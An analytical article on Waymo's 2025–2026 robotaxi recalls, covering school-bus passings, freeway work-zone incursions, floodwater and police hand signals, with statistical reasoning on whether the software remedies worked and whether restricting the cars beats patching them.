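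This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Atlanta passings began in May, months before the faulty release, so at least the earliest must have had another cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from September 25 to November 14, but Atlanta and Austin had recorded 25 passings by then. Some of the others may have involved the same fault without leading to a citation.

Koopman asks whether Waymo had failed to find or fix an old problem with how its cars behaved around school buses, or whether its validation had failed to stop a new one. The evidence suggests some of both. It also supports his point that millions of miles driven with earlier software did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses.

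### The November update and the December recall

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The filing gives no exact date, so it is unclear whether they found it before NHTSA opened its evaluation. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. The correction prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way.

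Engineers need to test a change like this for new errors. The old rule presumably existed because a robotaxi that doesn't move can block an ambulance. They should therefore check what an updated car does when it has stopped for a school bus and an ambulance comes up behind it.

On November 20, the Austin district complained that five of Waymo's 19 violations there had happened after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. All five happened by November 14, while Waymo was still installing the correction, so they show that Waymo reassured the district too early, not that the correction failed.

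The next violation is much stronger evidence because it happened on December 1, two weeks after Waymo updated every car. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district's police chief, who concluded that the programming changes had not resolved the problem. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but its remedy was the update they had already received.

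In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, according to an article reproduced by the Oregon Legislature. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed.

Even a perfect result in the parking lot would have been weak evidence that the fault was fixed. Suppose Waymo's cars met 500 stopped school buses a week in Austin and wrongly passed an average of 1.5, a failure rate of 0.3 percent. A test with 100 approaches would then produce no errors 74 percent of the time, even if the fault remained. The original fault also depended on the software classifying the car as blocking another vehicle, so a test without realistic traffic might never trigger it.

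By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Atlanta's count had risen to nine (Education Week, 2026). One of the Austin cars drove on because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, and the update to the priority rule could not have prevented that error. The NTSB also lists a January 14 violation involving a bus on a special-needs route, and it is still investigating the Austin incidents.

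### How long must a remedy work?

Austin's 19 violations over about 12.6 weeks come to 1.5 a week. If violations happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *t* school weeks is

e^(−1.5t)

For two weeks this is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. Two clean school weeks would therefore be fairly good evidence that something had changed.

That conclusion assumes that Waymo has as many cars on the road when buses are running as it did before, that the buses make as many stops, that the cameras work as well, and that the district checks the footage as carefully. The two weeks must also exclude holidays, and someone must choose them in advance, because a long enough record will probably contain two clean weeks by luck.

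The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, because Austin recorded 14 violations in the 11 weeks to November 5 and then five in nine days. If violations come in bursts, two-week periods without violations are more common than the formula predicts.

Passing the test also would not show that the cars had stopped breaking the law. If the update cut the rate to 0.5 a week, there would still be a 37 percent chance of two clean weeks. By the 3/r rule, Waymo would need 20 clean school weeks to show that the rate had fallen by at least nine-tenths, to 0.15 a week or less.

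The November update failed even the two-week test. Austin had roughly five school weeks between November 18 and mid-January, allowing for Thanksgiving and the winter break. At the old rate there would have been about 7.5 violations in that time, and the district recorded five. If the rate had not changed, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing five or fewer. The update may have helped, but the difference is too small to show that it did.

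The Austin test is even weaker evidence about other cities. Atlanta's six passings happened over perhaps 16 school weeks, or fewer than 0.4 a week. Even without a remedy, Atlanta would go two weeks with no passings about half the time, and it would take about eight such weeks to reach the same confidence as in Austin. If a city had recorded no passings before the update, their absence afterwards doesn't show that the update worked. Roads and traffic laws also differ, so a remedy that works in Austin may fail elsewhere.

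### Better than human drivers?

Waymo argued that its cars handle school buses better than people do. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the cars safely navigate thousands of encounters with school buses a week. He points to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin.

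Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* gives a ratio of 65, based on one violation for every 263 ordinary vehicles and one for every four Waymo cars.

The factor of 65 is a poor measure because a robotaxi drives during the morning and afternoon school bus runs, while many private cars rarely meet a stopped bus. If each Waymo car met 30 times as many buses as an ordinary car, the ratio would fall to about two. Waymo's claim also lacks the data for a fair comparison, because Peña gave neither an exact number of encounters nor a human rate. In December 2025, NHTSA asked the company how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, NHTSA could at least calculate Waymo's rate per encounter.

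### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into Waymo's school-bus remedy. The agency found that "a majority of incidents" happened after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

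By January, the two school districts had published counts of 25 passings up to the time Waymo finished the update and about eight afterwards, so their counts do not show that most came after it. The agency must either know of many more passings or be counting only certain kinds.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is better evidence than anything the company could offer in December. Austin had roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. If Austin's cameras would still have caught any violations, a clean record over those weeks would put the violation rate there below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the original rate.

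However, the statement comes from Waymo and counts only citations, so it leaves out any passing that no camera or police officer recorded. Waymo has also changed its software since the recall. NHTSA could accept that the cars now stop properly and still find that the November 2025 update, which the recall named as the remedy, was inadequate. NHTSA would then need to know which later change worked, so that Waymo does not undo it in a future release.

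### Cones on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix in six events on April 11 and 19, 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

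On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way, so the first measures had not been enough. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the work zone (a perception error), given too much weight to avoiding other hazards (a planning error), or both.

In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a May trip in which the car sped up even though he could see construction signs, lights and police. Police chased the car before it left the freeway.

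Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. On June 8 it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The remedy was an update meant to help the cars recognise work zones, weigh them more heavily against other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began installing the update on June 16 and started returning cars to freeways on June 25. By June 29, every vehicle capable of driving without a driver had the update.

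The new incidents Waymo reported in November began on October 1. There were eight by November 6 and three more on November 9, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. These included the incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280 that led to California's freeway ban.

If there were no incidents before October, the remedy had gone about 14 weeks without a failure, which looks convincing by the test used for Austin. The 13 spring incidents happened within 37 days, so if each is counted separately, nine days without an incident would be enough to suggest a change. However, they fell on only three dates, and several cars probably met the same closure. Counting each date as one event raises the requirement to about 37 days, still well under 14 weeks.

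Operating conditions may have changed in the autumn. Waymo had more cars, had added freeway rides in Austin in September, and may have encountered work zones with different layouts. A count of days without failures cannot show whether a fault was repaired or the cars had stopped encountering it. Waymo needed to know how many closures its cars had handled correctly, and how similar those closures were to the ones where they had failed.

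### California's order and two more recalls

On November 11, California's DMV issued an order banning Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways. The department cited repeated incursions into active work zones, including those of May 18, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. It said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions, CBS News reports. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the DMV considers lifting the ban.

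Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still developing the software fix and had taken its cars off freeways in the meantime.

The other recall followed a crash on May 8. A police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A human driver would normally remember the order after losing sight of the officer. The fault resembles the one in Uber's test car, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Waymo finished installing its correction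 on November 6, six months after the crash.

### Slowing down for floodwater

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and drove in anyway. Waymo responded to this single event the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its fleet off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes these limits as an interim remedy. NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy.

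The interim limits were sensible but only partly solved the problem. According to CBS News, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. A weather-based restriction works only if the company correctly predicts which streets will flood.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Incidents Waymo cited | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | Drives on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | 12 citations | Update, November 5–17, 2025 |
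| 26E026, May 2026 | Slows but does not stop for a flooded lane | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Enters freeway work zones | 3,871 | At least 13 | Freeway restriction, then an update |
| 26E086, November 2026 | Enters closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | Freeway withdrawal, update in development |
| 26E087, November 2026 | Moves after losing sight of an officer | 4,488 | 1 crash | Update, mid-September to November 6, 2026 |

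The vehicle counts rise mainly because the fleet grew.

### Restricting the cars or patching them on the road

Waymo took its cars off freeways after they entered work zones, but kept them on Austin's streets while it corrected their behaviour around school buses. The school district had asked it to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), or about 41 hours per school week. On November 24, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

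Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and cited its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians.

Restricting when the cars operate works even before anyone knows the cause of a fault. A car that is off the road while school buses are running cannot pass one, whether the fault lies in a priority rule, a perception error or a remote agent's answer. A patch removes only the causes that engineers have found, and the failures in Austin had more than one cause.

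A restriction could also lead to more injuries if people drive themselves instead. The ratio of one violation for every four Waymo cars implies about 100 cars in Austin. If each covered 10 miles an hour during the 41 hours each school week, the fleet would drive 41,000 miles a week. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so replacing those miles with human driving would add about one injury crash every eight school weeks. Over the same eight weeks, the Waymo cars would have illegally passed 12 buses at the original rate.

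By this calculation, the district's request would reduce injuries only if at least one in 12 illegal passings hurt someone. The two districts recorded 33 passings without a collision, which shows only that the risk was below about 9 percent per passing. It was probably far lower, because the cars could still detect and brake for a child. The calculation depends on Waymo's advantage holding in Austin and treats all injuries alike, although a child struck beside a school bus might be hurt much worse than the average crash victim. Still, it gives Waymo a reasonable defence against the demand to stop completely.

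Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to route around the buses. Either measure would have kept the cars in service while engineers looked for the remaining causes. Waymo should have taken one of these measures after December 1 at the latest, when it knew that its completed update had not stopped the violations.

Koopman also wants someone other than the company to decide when it must stop. He notes that a human driver with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence, and proposes a similar points system for automated vehicles. A fixed limit would be unfair to large fleets, which would reach it sooner than small fleets with the same error rate. A limit per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses would avoid this, but companies would have to report the encounters as well as the violations.
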